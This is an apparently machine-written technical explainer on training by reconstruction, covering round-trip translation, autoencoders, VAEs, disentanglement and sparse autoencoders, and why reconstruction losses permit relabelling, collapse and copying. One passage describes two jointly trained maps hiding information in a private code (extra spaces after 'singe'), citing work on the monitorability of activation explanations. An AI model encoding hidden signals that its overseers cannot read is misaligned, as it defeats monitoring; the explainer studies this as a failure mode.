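# When a Model's Own Reconstructions Define Its Training Target

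## How a model can be trained on its own reconstructions

Reconstruction training is a family of machine-learning methods that work without labelled examples. One part of a model transforms an input, another part reconstructs the input from the result, and the accuracy of the reconstruction determines how training changes both parts. A translation system can learn this way from English text alone. It translates an English sentence into Wolof, translates the Wolof back into English, and compares the two English sentences. Autoencoders, which compress data into a short code and expand it again, use the same idea. So do programs that turn horses into zebras in photographs and, since 2026, language models that describe their own internal states in words.

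Training on reconstructions is appealing because labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply them. But the training compares only the input with its reconstruction, and nobody checks the Wolof translation in between. A system can therefore score well, even perfectly, while its translations are wrong. Much of the research on these methods is about which wrong solutions score well and what keeps training from reaching them.

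### The round trip and its loss

Call the input x. A forward map F turns it into an intermediate z = F(x), which may be a translation, a code, an image or an explanation. A backward map G then tries to recover the input from z alone. Going out with F and back with G is a round trip, and training adjusts both maps to make the reconstruction loss small:

L(F, G) = E[ d(x, G(F(x))) ]

Here E is the average over the training inputs, and d is a measure of difference, such as the squared distance between vectors or the share of words that come back wrong. The intermediate enters the formula only as G's input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to put activations (the vectors of numbers inside a network) into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they point out that nothing in their objective makes the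 words readable or even related in meaning to the activation.

Many systems penalise reconstruction errors in both directions. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used two collections of images, such as horses and zebras, with no information about which pictures matched. They converted each horse image into a zebra image and back, then penalised the pixel difference between the original and the reconstruction. They did the same starting from zebra images. They compared this requirement to translating a sentence into French and back.

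In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) used a model's reconstructions of English sentences to train it to translate. They started with a pretrained model that covers some 200 languages. For each English sentence, the model sampled four translations into a language such as Wolof or Central Aymara, then four back-translations of each. The reward was the overlap between the recovered English and the original, measured with chrF++, a score based on short runs of characters. Across six languages, the average chrF++ of the smaller of their two models, measured against reference translations, rose from 34.91 to 36.49. Because a nonsensical translation could still earn a reward based on the recovered English, Attia and Fikri had separate language models rate the translations' fluency, which rose in five of the six languages.

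### Two kinds of circularity

In that experiment, people wrote the English sentences used as the target, so the model could change only the intermediate. A different circularity arises when the model also produces the target, as when a language model trains on text it wrote earlier. The target then changes as the model changes.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die produce no 2, reweighting the die to match those rolls reduces the probability of a 2 to zero, and it stays there however often the procedure is repeated. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73 percent of the time. Language models lose rare patterns first, and the losses can show after a few rounds, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing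 real data into each round mitigates the collapse for a broad range of statistical models.

A round trip with real targets is partly protected against this, because a model that can no longer produce the word "dog" is penalized whenever "dog" appears in the data. Its weak point is that the intermediate is unconstrained, as a language of three words can show.

### Three words, six dictionaries

Suppose the source language consists of "cat", "dog" and "fish", which make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of running text. The target language has "chat", "chien" and "poisson". F is a dictionary from the first language to the second, and G is a dictionary back. If F gives each source word its own target word, G can undo it exactly. There are six such dictionaries:

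| cat, dog, fish become | Words recovered | Words translated correctly | Resulting frequency of chat, chien, poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat, chien, poisson | 100% | 100% | 50, 30, 20 |
| chat, poisson, chien | 100% | 50% | 50, 20, 30 |
| poisson, chien, chat | 100% | 30% | 20, 30, 50 |
| chien, chat, poisson | 100% | 20% | 30, 50, 20 |
| chien, poisson, chat | 100% | 0% | 20, 50, 30 |
| poisson, chat, chien | 100% | 0% | 30, 20, 50 |

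All six three-word dictionaries give zero reconstruction loss, although five are wrong and two of those get every word wrong. A relabelling is a consistent but wrong correspondence that the backward map undoes exactly. With ten words, there would be 3,628,800 dictionaries, and all but one would be wrong.

More training on the same objective will not repair a wrong dictionary either. The algorithm that Attia and Fikri used compares each sampled output with the average of its group, so when every output in the group earns the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update. This happens to a model with a perfect but wrong dictionary. The model has reached a fixed point, a state that further training on the objective leaves unchanged. The fixed point is degenerate because the model satisfies the objective without doing the task.

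The last column of the table suggests a way to rule out wrong dictionaries. If ordinary text in the target language contains 50 percent "chat", 30 percent "chien" and 20 percent "poisson", only the correct dictionary reproduces those frequencies. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with images. Besides training their maps on the round trip, they trained them to produce pictures that a second network could not distinguish from real members of the other collection. But suppose "cat" and "dog" each make up 40 percent of the source text, and "chat" and "chien" are equally frequent in the target. Swapping their translations changes no frequencies, so the combined objective does not favour the correct dictionary over the swapped one.

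*ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the smallest case, with two equally frequent symbols on each side. Matching frequencies alone permits any blend of the two possible pairings, including one in which each symbol goes to either partner at random. Adding a reconstruction loss rules out the blends, because a symbol can't be reliably recovered from a randomly chosen partner. This leaves two consistent pairings, only one of which is wanted, and the loss doesn't determine which one training will find.

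Real languages offer more clues than word counts alone. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) print three Welsh sentences about which animal eats which, beside four English ones. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does so in the English, so the two words can be matched, which also identifies "eog" as "salmon". They consider only one-to-one translators, all of which would pass a round trip perfectly, so the choice among them depends entirely on a model of which target sentences are plausible.

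Their error bound for such "who eats whom" languages has two parts. One shrinks as the amount of source text m grows. The other does not depend on m and is of order log n / (α²d), where n is the number of things the target language can name, d the average number of facts about each, and α the agreement between the facts in the two languages. Even unlimited text can leave ambiguities, for instance where several groups of three animals are related in the same way, but there are few of these when the languages describe a rich enough set of facts. This gives some reason to expect relabelling to be less of a threat for whole human languages than for three nouns. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a model to translate between English and French without any sentence pairs.

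### Constants, copies and hidden marks

F can map different words to the same word. If it outputs "chat" for everything, G can do no better than output "cat" every time, which is right for half the words in the text. This is an extreme case of collapse, the loss of differences between inputs. In a milder case, F merges only "dog" and "fish" into one target word, and G still recovers 80 percent of the text by always translating that word as "dog".

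Training may not leave the constant solution quickly, even though perfect scores are available elsewhere. Once G outputs "cat" for every input, no change in F alone affects the score, and as long as F outputs a single word, G can do no better than "cat". Zhu and colleagues saw collapse when they trained a map only to match the target collection, without a round trip. Standard procedures often mapped all input images to the same output image, and training stopped making progress.

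By contrast, copying makes recovery trivial. If F may output source words, it can pass "cat" through as "cat". The three-word target vocabulary rules this out, but a neural translator can write any string. If F were such a translator and returned its English input unchanged, it would earn the highest possible reward from a score on the recovered English.

A fourth failure is harder to spot because the intermediate may look right. English distinguishes monkeys from apes, while everyday French calls both "singe". A correct translation loses the distinction, which raises the reconstruction loss. Two maps that train together can avoid this increase if F writes one space after "singe" for a monkey and two for an ape. The spacing is a private code, a convention that only the trained pair can read, and the loss is lower for the doctored translation than for the correct one. *On the Monitorability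 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver share a reward when the receiver acts appropriately, and a signal has no meaning beyond the convention they settle into.

### Why the loss cannot tell relabellings apart

The six dictionaries are an instance of a general fact. Take any pair of maps F and G, good or bad, and any invertible relabelling h of the intermediates, such as a swap of "chat" and "chien". Let the new forward map apply F and then h. Let the new backward map apply the inverse of h and then G. For every input x,

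G(h⁻¹(h(F(x)))) = G(F(x)),

since h⁻¹ cancels h before G sees anything. The output is the same for each input, so the loss is the same too, whatever measure of difference d one chooses. A better measure of similarity between x and its recovery is therefore no help against relabelling.

A requirement on frequencies leaves only the relabellings that preserve them. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved that such relabellings exist whenever two items are equally frequent or the data vary continuously, as images do. Networks can also find them. Moriakov and colleagues trained the method of Zhu and colleagues to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The natural answer is to change nothing, but the network learned to permute the digits, turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2.

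Information theory gives a second view of the same limit. Let G now assign a probability G(x|z) to each possible input instead of naming one, and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true input. The entropy H(x) measures the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees z, and the mutual information I(x; z) is the part of that uncertainty that z removes. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived in 2003 the inequality

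H(x) + E[log G(x|z)] ≤ I(x; z).

The proof starts from the definition I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x|z), where H(x|z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. The true probabilities of x given z have the highest possible average log score, which is exactly −H(x|z). So E[log G(x|z)] is at most −H(x|z), with equality when G matches the true probabilities. Since the data fix H(x), a better reconstruction score raises the lower bound on the information z carries about x.

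In the three-word language, H(x) is about 1.49 bits. Each of the six dictionaries lets G recover the input with certainty, so each carries the full 1.49 bits, as does copying. Merging "dog" and "fish" leaves 1 bit, and the constant map leaves none. Mutual information therefore distinguishes collapse from the other cases but doesn't distinguish the correct dictionary from the five wrong ones, because it depends on how well z distinguishes the inputs, not on what z means to a reader. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to explanations of activations, where text can earn reward by helping recovery even if its claims are unsupported.

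Round trips sometimes produce useful results partly because of the networks. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) used networks that are invertible by construction, so the true mutual information was the same at every setting of their parameters. Training them on halves of handwritten digits with standard estimates of that information still made their codes more useful to a simple classifier. The paper also trained the same architecture to make the classifier perform badly, and found settings that did worse than raw pixels, which gave about 85 percent accuracy. Since the information was equal in both cases, the difference came from where the estimator and the training procedure had steered the network, and nothing guarantees that this bias will be favourable.

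### Anchors

A more dependable approach is to add an anchor, which is anything from outside the loop that restricts the solutions. The simplest anchor is labelled pairs. Telling the system that "cat" is "chat" leaves two of the six dictionaries, and adding that "dog" is "chien" leaves only the correct one. Li and colleagues conclude that paired samples are needed to remove the ambiguity completely, though a small set may be enough to point to the right configuration. Word frequencies in the target language are a weaker anchor because they can't separate equally frequent words, such as "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example.

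Other anchors depend on where training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used supervised training on written summaries to prepare both of their maps before the loop began, and added a penalty that kept the explanations readable. Attia and Fikri started with a model that could already translate, and penalised departures from a reference copy of it. They updated that copy every 16 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could drift but not how far it could drift overall.

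## Autoencoders: copying the input, scrambling the code, ignoring the code

In an autoencoder, the intermediate is a list of numbers called the code. The forward map is called the encoder and the backward map is called the decoder. Researchers usually want the code itself, for example to compress images or to give a classifier a better starting point. Nobody knows in advance which code is right, so it has to be chosen using the reconstruction loss. Since the 1980s, researchers have found relabelling, copying and collapse in autoencoders, often in models simple enough to analyse exactly.

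### The linear autoencoder

The simplest autoencoder has no nonlinearities. Its encoder multiplies an input of n numbers by a matrix B to get a code of p numbers, and its decoder multiplies the code by a matrix A. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the complete shape of its loss,

E[ ‖x − ABx‖² ].

A and B enter only through their product, and for any invertible p × p matrix C,

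(AC)(C⁻¹B) = AB.

A network with the code C⁻¹Bx and the decoder AC therefore reconstructs every input the same way as the original network. This is the same argument as for relabelled dictionaries, with C⁻¹ in place of h. For instance, the code (a, b) could become (a + b, a − b), because half the sum of the new numbers is a and half their difference is b.

The loss determines which information about the input the code keeps. Data vary along n perpendicular directions, the principal components, each with its own variance. When the code holds p numbers, the best network projects every input onto the subspace spanned by the p directions with the largest variances, and its loss is the sum of the other variances. Suppose three uncorrelated measurements have variances of 5, 3 and 1, and the code holds two numbers. The best network keeps the first two measurements, in any invertible mixture, and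 its loss is 1.

A network that keeps the measurements with variances 5 and 1 has a loss of 3, and the gradient there is also zero. But tilting its second direction by a small angle θ towards the neglected measurement raises the variance captured along it from 1 to 1 + 2 sin²θ, which lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle. Baldi and Hornik proved that every stationary point other than the global minimum is a saddle, provided the covariance matrix is invertible and the variances differ. These saddles include networks that leave part of the code unused and the network that outputs zero for everything. Collapse in a linear autoencoder is thus a fixed point that a small disturbance can end. Scrambling by C doesn't change the loss, so further training on the loss doesn't push the network to undo it.

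Escaping a saddle can still take time. In a companion paper, Baldi noted that the lower the loss at a saddle, the fewer directions lead down from it. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth. The paper also proved that deeper networks have saddles with no direction of negative curvature.

Baldi and Hornik expected ordinary training to end at a random-looking C. They thought this explained why the units of the code had shared the work evenly in earlier simulations, and why the connection with principal components had not been apparent.

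### Copying, and the remedy of damaged inputs

If the code has as many numbers as the input, AB can equal the identity matrix. The loss is then zero, even if the network has found no structure in the data. Wide nonlinear autoencoders can also copy their input without finding structure. The early remedy was a narrow code, which forces compression but also limits how many features the network can represent.

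Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, found a way to keep wide codes. For each training image they chose a fixed share of the pixels at random and set them to zero. The encoder received the damaged image x̃, while the loss compared the output with the undamaged original:

E[ d(x, G(F(x̃))) ].

If a quarter of the pixels in a 784-pixel image are blanked out, a network that copies its input reproduces the 196 blanks, and each blank that replaced a non-zero pixel counts as an error. To do better, the network must infer the missing pixels from the surviving ones, which requires some knowledge of how pixels depend on each other.

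They used the resulting encoders to initialise three-layer classifiers and compared them with classifiers initialised by ordinary autoencoders. On handwritten digits over photographic backgrounds, the error rate fell from 23.00 to 16.68 percent. When the digits were also rotated, it fell from 51.93 to 44.49 percent. Two of the eight tasks showed no gain. The error rates for rotated digits on a plain background were practically equal, and the rate for telling convex from non-convex shapes rose slightly, from 18.41 to 19.06 percent. On most tasks the best network had a first layer wider than its input, typically with about 2,000 units. Many units trained without corruption still looked as they had at random initialisation, while training with corruption made more of them respond to strokes and other recognisable shapes.

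Unsupervised translation systems later corrupted sentences for the same purpose, to stop a model from copying them word for word. Corruption does not prevent relabelling, however, because a decoder can undo an invertible scramble of the code whether the encoder saw a clean input or a corrupted one.

### Paying for information

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, dates from 2013 and replaces the single code for each input with a probability distribution q(z|x), usually a Gaussian cloud. The decoder draws a code from the cloud and assigns a probability p(x|z) to each possible input. The designer also fixes a prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, which describes how codes should be distributed overall. Training maximises the average over inputs of

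E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction score, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the true input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud for one input is from the prior and is zero only if the two match. Without the divergence term, the encoder would shrink each cloud to a point and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder. Together, the two terms form a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the input. This bound is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

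The second term acts as a price on information. Averaged over the inputs, it equals the mutual information I(x; z) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, which is never negative. The inequality of Barber and Agakov limits the average reconstruction score to I(x; z) − H(x). Together, these give

average ELBO ≤ [I(x; z) − H(x)] − I(x; z) = −H(x).

The second term subtracts at least as much from the objective as the code adds to the reconstruction score. A decoder that can model the data perfectly without the code already reaches the maximum of −H(x), so ignoring the code is optimal.

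In the three-word language, a decoder that ignores the code and always predicts "cat", "dog" and "fish" with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent has a reconstruction score of −1.49 bits and no penalty. The correct dictionary has a perfect reconstruction score of 0, but its penalty depends on the prior. If the prior matches the French word frequencies, the penalty is 1.49 bits and the dictionary ties with the decoder that ignores the code. If the prior gives the three French words equal probability, the penalty is 1.58 bits and the dictionary's total score is lower than that decoder's.

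Early image VAEs had weak decoders that predicted each pixel independently given the code, so the code had to capture how pixels vary together. Text decoders are much stronger, because they predict each word from the words before it. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained VAEs on sentences and found that nearly all straightforward runs ended with q(z|x) equal to the prior for every input, which is called posterior collapse. In their account, the code is noisy early in training and the previous words are easier to use, so the decoder learns to ignore the code. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder, so the model stays collapsed.

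They tried two remedies. They raised the weight of the KL term gradually from zero to one, so that the encoder could start to store information before the full penalty applied, and they hid some of the previous words from the decoder. With both remedies, on a standard collection of English text, the KL term rose only to 2, and the total loss on test sentences was 101, against 100 for a language model without a code. When the decoder saw no previous words at all, the KL term reached 15 and the code lowered the loss from 135 to 125. The code was useful mainly when the decoder was poor, as one would expect from the bound.

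### Disputed causes of collapse

Many researchers blamed the KL term, since it directly rewards clouds that match the prior. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, tested this explanation on a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. The decoder models the input as Wz + μ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The exact likelihood log p(x) can be computed for this model and contains no KL term, so they compared its maxima with those of the ELBO. They proved that the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks, so any collapsed solution in which training can get stuck is also a local maximum of the likelihood.

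The noise level σ² determines whether such a solution is stable. A code number that the decoder ignores stays unused if σ² exceeds the variance of every direction still available to it, because treating that variation as noise gives a lower loss. In the example with variances of 5, 3 and 1, the model uses two code numbers when σ² is fixed at 2, one when it is fixed at 4, and none when it is fixed at 6. If training also adjusts σ², the collapsed solutions of the linear model become saddle points.

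Nonlinear VAEs only partly followed this pattern. Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200 code numbers on handwritten digits, and counted a code number as collapsed if its KL divergence stayed below 0.01 for at least 99 percent of the inputs.

| Starting σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | ELBO, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | ELBO, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.88% | −1,450.3 | 73.75% | −1,022.2 |
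| 1 | 27.38% | −1,022.1 | 47.88% | −1,011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.25% | −3,697.3 | 29.25% | −1,025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −38,612.5 | 23.00% | −1,030.6 |

Less noise led to less collapse, as the linear theory predicts. But the starting value of σ² still mattered when training could adjust it, which suggests that nonlinear models do get stuck. The model with the best ELBO had lost almost half of its code numbers, so a high ELBO is not evidence that a model uses its code well. Gradually raising the KL weight did not solve the problem, because the code typically collapsed again once the weight reached its normal value.

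Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, explained posterior collapse through the model and the data, without appealing to optimisation. They called a code non-identifiable if p(x|z) is the same for every z, and proved that the exact posterior collapses to the prior if and only if this holds. The proof uses only Bayes' rule, p(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z), by which the posterior equals the prior exactly when p(x|z) does not depend on z.

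In their example, they fit a flexible model whose code has two possible values to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. In one solution each value stands for a real cluster, while in another both values stand for the whole data set. Both solutions reach the maximum likelihood, so even perfect optimisation could end in either.

As a remedy, they built decoders that are injective, meaning that different codes always give different distributions over inputs. On small images of clothing, the share of code numbers that respond to the input rose from 0.1 to 1.0, and the test log-likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yahoo text, the share rose from 0 to 0.8 with almost no change in likelihood. Training takes more computation because the decoder is the gradient of another network. Injectivity guarantees only that the exact posterior doesn't collapse, and the encoder's approximation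 to it still can.

The theorem describes the collapsed state precisely but doesn't explain why training so often reaches it. The noise experiments of Lucas and colleagues and the vanishing gradients that Bowman and colleagues saw are more informative on that question. In both accounts, the KL term is not the whole cause. Wang and colleagues also saw a simple linear model collapse as its noise increased, even with exact inference.

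Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) refined the threshold in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They found that the code collapses when σ² exceeds the largest variance in the data, which would be 5 in the example, and their experiments across several architectures were consistent with this. *λ-VAE* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the first signs of collapse cause further collapse, and proposes equalising variances as a remedy.

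### Independent factors can still be scrambled

An injective decoder rules out collapse but not relabelling, because it remains injective when combined with an invertible scramble. A linear VAE allows less relabelling. Lucas and colleagues proved that at its optimum it recovers the individual principal components when their variances differ, whereas a linear autoencoder recovers only the subspace they span. Rotating the code does not change the likelihood, but their encoder models the code numbers as uncorrelated given the input, which matches the true posterior only if the decoder's columns are perpendicular. The proof does not extend to nonlinear encoders.

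Many researchers hoped for a similar effect in nonlinear models. They wanted disentangled codes, in which each number tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position. They usually added a penalty that pushes the code numbers towards statistical independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough to guarantee disentanglement.

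Their theorem concerns any d > 1 independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁)⋯p(z_d). It states that infinitely many invertible maps f mix the factors completely, so that almost everywhere each output depends on every input, and yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. The proof builds such a map in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its quantile, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
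2. Convert each uniform number to a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians is equally spread in all directions, so this leaves it unchanged.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

For two factors that are already standard Gaussian, say size s and position t, only the third step matters. One suitable matrix gives the new code

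(0.8s − 0.6t, −0.6s − 0.8t).

Each new number has variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are again independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first reverses the mixing generates the same images as before, so a method given only images cannot determine which pair is size and position. Swapping two equally frequent words was the discrete version of this problem. The prior corresponds to the word frequencies, and it cannot rule out any scramble that leaves it unchanged.

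The theorem applies to arbitrary models and data, so real images might still have enough structure to favour the right code. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, combining six VAE methods, seven sets of images with known factors, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

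The researchers also could not identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that had scored best on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 percent of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3 percent when the data set changed, and 54.9 percent when the measure changed too. The study also found no reliable sign that classifiers need fewer examples when they work from a more disentangled code, although few of its models were well disentangled.

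### Assumptions that narrow the choice

To exclude the scrambles, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restricts the decoder so that changing different code numbers must move the output in perpendicular directions. This restriction identifies the factors if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which covers unrestricted models and concludes that some restriction is necessary, although the paper presents the result as a challenge to the theorem. The Gaussian exception also fits the example above. If a decoder preserves distances, rotating its code leaves the output directions perpendicular, and if the factors are Gaussian, the distribution of codes does not reveal the rotation either.

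Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that are often conflated under the word "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the real factors behind the data. They proved that when a decoder barely distorts distances, the codes from different training runs agree closely up to a rotation, reflection or shift. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then find the rotation, because a mixture of independent factors tends to look more Gaussian than the factors themselves. The result matches the real factors only if the process that generated the data also approximately preserves distances.

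Applying ICA to the codes of plain autoencoders on four sets of images raised modularity, the degree to which each number in the code tracks a single factor, from 0.39 to 0.65 on average. The best specialised VAE averaged 0.59. On photographs of a real robot, the specialised method still scored higher, at 0.51 against 0.44. The comparison used labels to choose each model's settings, so it doesn't solve the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found.

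A test on microscope images of cells shows that the choice of rotation matters in practice. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues took codes from a large pretrained autoencoder and trained classifiers to detect whether a gene in the cell had been disrupted. For all six genes, the classifiers generalised better to new batches of images when the codes were rotated by ICA than when they were rotated randomly. For one gene, the score was 0.711 with ICA and 0.668 with random rotation, where 0.5 is chance. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so the gain came only from how the information was arranged in the code.

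Other restrictions give weaker guarantees. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) allows the learned decoder no more links between code numbers and outputs than the true process has. It proves a form of identifiability for sets of factors, not for each factor separately. Dropping reconstruction does not avoid the ambiguity. *DSReg* (2026) notes that most identifiability results rely on reconstruction or likelihood. It also notes that a method that only makes the representations of related inputs agree identifies Gaussian factors up to a rotation. Such methods also need separate constraints against collapse, since the model produces its own target.

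Scrambled codes are again a practical problem in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret the activations of language models. These autoencoders have far more code numbers than inputs but allow only a few to be non-zero at a time, and each code number has its own direction in a learned dictionary. Researchers often read these directions as the concepts the language model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 code numbers on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed between runs. The runs shared only 30 percent of their features.

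Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. The other features matter little individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, which each run divides into different features. Baldi and Hornik found the same pattern in linear networks, where the subspace is determined but the directions within it are arbitrary.

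Even with a fixed dictionary, a point can have more than one code. Suppose a dictionary for the plane has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the two diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The point (3, 1) is three steps along the first direction plus one along the second, but also two steps along the first diagonal plus one along the other. Both codes use two directions and reconstruct the point perfectly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative with the same reconstruction accuracy but different active features. Codes become nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves their lengths for the combinations of features that occur in the data. Two modified autoencoders based on this analysis were more consistent between runs and reconstructed better than the standard version.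 However, consistency is the weaker of the two kinds of identifiability, and nobody can measure the stronger kind without access to the true concepts.

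## Round-trip translation as a test of translation quality

Free online translation services appeared in the 1990s, and many of their users could not read the language they were translating into. To judge a translation, they had the same service translate it back and compared the result with their original text. Journalists did this for comic effect, and some websites recommended it as a check. Specialists had long distrusted the method, but as Somers noted in *Round-Trip Translation* (2005), hardly anyone had measured how misleading it was. The round trip here only measures finished translation systems, and nobody adjusts either direction of translation to improve the score.

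### One score for two translations

A round-trip score depends on two translations, and a user who cannot read the intermediate text cannot tell which one went wrong. Somers gave the translation service Babelfish the sentence "Select this link to look at our home page". The Italian translation was acceptable, apart from a possible gender error, but the English came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", and a user who could not read Italian would probably have blamed the Italian translation.

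Translating a bad translation back can also recover the original phrase. Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, because it took "tit" for the bird and left "tat" in English. Translating this back turned the bird into "tit" again and left "tat" unchanged, which restored the phrase perfectly. "Tit" is a small case of relabelling, and "tat" is a case of copying.

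Exact recovery is also too strict a standard, since even two good human translators would rarely reproduce the exact wording. A test therefore needs to measure how close the recovered text is to the original.

### BLEU

The usual measure was BLEU, which dates from 2002 and counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting a repeated sequence no more often than the reference contains it. Then

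BLEU = b · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

The factor b is exp(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. An output that matches the reference exactly has a BLEU score of 1. The reference is a human translation when BLEU is used to score a forward translation, and the original text when it is used to score a round trip.

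Suppose the original is "the committee will meet again on Friday morning", and it comes back with "Monday" instead of "Friday". The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, so BLEU is 0.71. If it comes back as "on Friday morning the committee will meet again", the shares are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, and BLEU is 0.69. The version with the wrong day therefore scores slightly higher than the one that harmlessly changes the word order.

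### Somers's two experiments

In the first experiment, Somers tested whether round trips could identify the best translation system. He took four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist offices and two from European Parliament proceedings. Five free online services translated each text between English and either French or German, and then back. Somers scored each forward translation against a human translation and each round trip against the original, which gave 20 pairs of scores.

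The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.04 for BLEU and 0.61 for an F-score, which combines the share of output words found in the reference with the share of reference words found in the output. Somers considered even 0.61 far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the service with the best forward score came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

Round trips often scored higher than forward translations, especially when the forward translation was poor. Somers explained that the systems translated word for word when they could not analyse a sentence. Doing this in both directions recovers much of the original vocabulary, which raises the BLEU score. One sentence about a Russian court ruling came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have", and Somers reported a BLEU score of 0.59 for it. The standard formula gives the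 full sentence only about 0.19, so his version of BLEU seems to have penalised scrambled word order unusually lightly. This may have contributed to the poor correlation.

The second experiment tested whether a round trip could predict how well a system would translate a particular text. Somers used one mid-ranking service, Freetranslation, on three texts from the first experiment and three easier ones: the story of Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The easy texts had better forward BLEU scores, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score. With only six texts, either figure could easily arise by chance.

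Somers concluded that round trips were good for "absolutely nothing", but added that human judges might reach a different result. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts also rejected the method in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, even after combining several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors.

In *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, Aiken and Park (2010) had an English speaker rate ten passages that Google Translate had translated into Korean and back. The same person rated Google's English translations of Korean versions of those passages written by a fluent speaker. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65, and neither tracked BLEU. The correlation is weak evidence that round trips predict forward quality, because Google's Korean-to-English system produced both English versions and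 nobody rated Google's Korean translations. Researchers still cite the result as evidence for that claim.

### Copying and the old negative result

Part of the problem was that BLEU penalises paraphrases, as Moon, Cho and Park (2020) pointed out in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*. They used measures of similarity in meaning instead. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking farm machinery manuals, round-trip scores based on such measures agree well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

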